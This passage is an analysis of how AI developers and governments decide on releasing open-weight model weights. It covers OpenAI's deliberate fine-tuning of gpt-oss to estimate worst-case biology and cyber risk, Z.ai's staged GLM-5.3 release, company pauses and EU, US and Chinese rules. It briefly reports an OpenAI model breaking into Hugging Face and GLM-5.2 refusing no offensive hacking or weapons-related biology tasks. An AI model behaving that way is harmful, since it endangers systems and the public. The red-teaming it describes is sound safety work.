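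Google can also depart from its usual recommendations for guarding a model's weights against theft if its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. Taken literally, this means any level of security would be enough once a similar open-weight model exists. Google can also publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Anthropic has reduced what it promises to do regardless of its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic argues in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates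 what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic can go ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models pose similar risks. If it uses this argument and considers the industry-wide risk high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve it along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These approvals make the argument harder to use casually, though everyone who gives them has ties to the company.

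The policy has a separate commitment for when Anthropic is ahead. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The company will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained any catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A convincing sign that a competitor was about to catch up would end the commitment, even if the competitor had released nothing.

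The July policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it has no rule for when an open-weight equivalent would justify releasing a model like Mythos more widely.

Meta starts its assessment of a new model by comparing it with similar ones. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes choosing a "reference class" from Meta's and other developers' models, evaluating those models, and publishing the results alongside the new model's. Meta uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. It says the same standards apply to its open, controlled and closed deployments of frontier models. If Meta later opens a closed model, it must update its published risk assessment.

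That last rule would apply to Muse Spark 1.2. In August 2026, when it was Meta's most advanced model on the market, the company said it planned to publish the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta could cite those companies' models as evidence that another open release adds little risk, a claim it would have to test, or simply as competitors it wants to beat.

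OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid a baseline that moves with every release by comparing new models to those or other tools from a fixed year. OpenAI defines High skill in biology by comparing what a novice could do with the model to what the novice could do with tools available in 2021. Anthropic compares a model's help with novel biological and chemical weapons to the help available from the best AI models of 2023. Capable open models therefore can't move a new model back below these thresholds, but they can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, because its safety group takes into account the risk from other companies' models.

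### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Under its framework, tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

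Zhang reports that on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already downloadable, performed about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score, so the test had little room left to separate them.

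Wallace and colleagues thought the release was acceptable for two reasons. Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields. It also did not substantially advance what open models could do, though it might add slightly to their capabilities in biology.

The comparison with o3 mattered more, because it would have supported release even if no other open model had existed. The comparison with other open models depended on timing. R1-0528 had been out for about ten weeks and Kimi K2 for less than four, so gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step if it had been released in the spring. The same reasoning would not have supported publishing the weights of GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss and treated as High in biology.

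A worst-case test can also become outdated. OpenAI's team had plenty of computing power and knew the model well, so few criminals could have done better in August 2025. But training methods improve, and the weights stay available. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from a model.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

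Z.ai also tested before publishing, but on a much tighter schedule. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted security partners first tried the model under controlled conditions, and Z.ai then opened its hosted service to more users. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The company said it chose this order because of the risk of misuse.

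This was more caution than Z.ai had shown two months earlier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could help with weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test.

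While GLM-5.3 was available only through Z.ai's own service, the company could monitor how people used it and cut off their access. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can no longer do either once it publishes the weights. They do not explain what the evaluations of GLM-5.3 found, what Z.ai changed as a result, or what finding would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the release depended on the evaluations or only on a fixed waiting period.

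Two weeks is also too short for most defenders. Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how much so. With defenders who need three months on average and attackers who need six, the chance that defenders finish within 14 days, while attackers still have nothing, is

$$\frac{4}{6}\left(1-e^{-6\times 14/365}\right)\approx 0.14$$

The same assumptions gave 63 percent for a six-month window. Even 14 percent is a favourable estimate for Z.ai, because its partners' role was to evaluate the model and they may not have used it to fix anything.

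### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two large closed developers also slowed down in 2026, mainly because of what their own models could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, so the clause on rivals' releases may change.

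On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic could presumably still give such models to selected users, as it did through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic tied the pause to the quality of its own filters, so an open-weight equivalent would not automatically end the pause. It would make the pause less useful, though, because filters on a hosted Claude model can't stop somebody who has downloaded an equally capable one. If improving the filters takes longer than the current lag between closed models and their open-weight replicas, Anthropic will have to decide whether withholding its model still reduces misuse or mainly sends customers elsewhere.

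### Proposals for releasing weights in stages

A developer can make access to a hosted model wider or narrower as it learns more, but it can publish a given set of weights only once. Staged release of an open-weight model therefore depends on what the developer does before the last step. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
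|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publish the weights with full documentation and collect reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Open access in steps, admit vetted researchers and auditors, or offer a hosted service while assessing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

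To place a model in a zone, they want the developer to attack it as a hostile user would, by retraining it, editing its weights and trying to restore dangerous skills. Auditors should have full access to the weights. The developer should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models, and repeat the relevant tests after any important change to its data, training or tools.

Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for equally capable closed ones, since more people can alter them and nobody can monitor them all. The limits also depend on how well society can cope. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is less dangerous if hospitals install fixes quickly, so the same model might belong in a different zone two years later.

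This fits badly with another part of Tse and colleagues' proposal, which would require the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. A model's distance from the leader is a poor measure of danger. If OpenAI or Anthropic released something better, GLM-5.3 would move towards the lightest tier even though its ability to attack Firefox had not changed. Tse and colleagues also want periodic reviews of accumulated risk, which could correct this if they measure models against fixed levels of skill.

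Zhang asks for a different kind of evidence, a description of the attacker. A test result means little unless the reader knows whose abilities it represents. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, for example, it assumed an attacker who could run demanding training, so the results apply more to a capable team than to a lone novice.

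Developers would write the description before running the tests, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial before they see its results. That would stop them from deciding afterwards that only the attackers who failed were realistic. Zhang deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how to stage a release, so the proposal would only make the evidence for a decision clearer.

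### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers who publish a model's weights and design under a free licence skip some of the technical documentation it requires for general-purpose models. They must still follow EU copyright rules and publish a summary of the model's training data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. According to Tse and colleagues, developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests on them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, even if they are released under an open licence. Reporting is harder for open-weight developers because they learn of misuse only when somebody else notices it.

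Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 percent below the threshold. The estimate is too rough to establish which side the model is on, but a result this close shows how an open-weight developer could build a model that is strong in cybersecurity without automatically taking on the heavier duties.

The Act also covers people who modify somebody else's model. They become responsible as its provider if they significantly change its general abilities or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. For V4-Pro, using the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, that is about

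$$\frac{6.7\text{ million}}{3}\approx 2.2\text{ million GPU-hours}$$

or $4.5 million. This suits large firms that retrain a model extensively, but it suits specialised replicas badly. Somebody could add a dangerous skill with a few thousand dollars of post-training and remain far below the guideline. Tse and colleagues note that it is generally unsettled who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

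None of these computing thresholds depends on whether an equivalent model is already available. This makes them easier to apply than the companies' comparisons with rivals, but it also means a developer can't avoid the duties by pointing to somebody else's copy.

### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, mainly requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, and does not prescribe particular safeguards. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, so V4-Pro falls far below it.

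SB 53 directly addresses one version of the argument from replication. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general model such as GPT or Claude). A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats what is in a textbook, but not that a rival's downloadable model would give the same answer. This keeps the baseline for information from moving as new models are released. The exclusion applies less clearly to skills such as building an attack, where the model does the work instead of passing on facts.

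In mid-2026, the US federal government had only voluntary measures for frontier models. The Next Web reports that the White House's framework provided for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but did not cover open ones. If so, the government could review a closed model but not an open-weight model with similar capabilities. Review before release would arguably matter more for the open model, since the developer can fix or withdraw only the closed one afterwards.

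In the summer of 2026, American companies and researchers disagreed about whether open weights needed more restraint. The open letter that Microsoft organised in July defended them, and in August Zuckerberg urged Washington to support American open models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, pointed to his company's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in and said systems that stop one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thought the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's main objection to open weights had shifted from intellectual property theft to safety.

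Congress had not settled the matter by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, describes three proposals to regulate frontier AI, each of which would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which for open weights would be the government's last chance to act. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule would need to specify whether the original developer of an open-weight model is liable for copies that others have altered.

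If releasing weights required national approval, a US regulator could stop Meta from publishing them, but it would have much less power over a Chinese company whose files people can download from servers around the world. The faster foreign developers match American models, the less a US-only restriction would limit access to those models' capabilities.

China's approach does little to fill that gap. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control of AI. Graham Webster of Stanford says that Chinese rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules and tell users about risks. It also recommends that they specify prohibited uses, but a prohibition in a licence won't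 stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

Zhang notes that British and American agencies have both called restricting the release of weights one of the strongest available safeguards, but that governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict release.

### Forecasts and later checks

Most of these rules do not require anyone to predict when a replica will appear. OpenAI can use its clause only after confirming that a rival has released a comparable model. Google compares against models that are already public, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In each case, it is difficult to determine whether the other model is equivalent, but better testing can help.

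Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead depends on a forecast of what its competitors will soon develop. The policy doesn't define "soon" in months or set a minimum probability. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to selected users also rested on an expectation that similar models would eventually become widely available, though the company didn't need an exact date to begin fixing software.

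Anthropic comes closest to requiring a later check. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report in which it reviews certain earlier decisions and changes in its safeguards. For models it began using internally between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. A mistaken view of competitors could come up in this discussion, but the policy does not require Anthropic to record when it expected an equivalent model to appear and compare that with what happened. Anthropic also arranges for outside reviewers to check about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but they do not assess whether its judgements turned out to be right.

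Developers could easily add such a check. IAPS's April forecast of a Chinese model at Mythos's level specified a country, a level of skill and a date, so anyone could check it when GLM-5.3 came out. A developer that withholds a model could publish the same details, along with the tests that would establish a match. A developer that releases a model on the grounds that copies are imminent could do the same, but it could not take back the weights if the forecast proved wrong.
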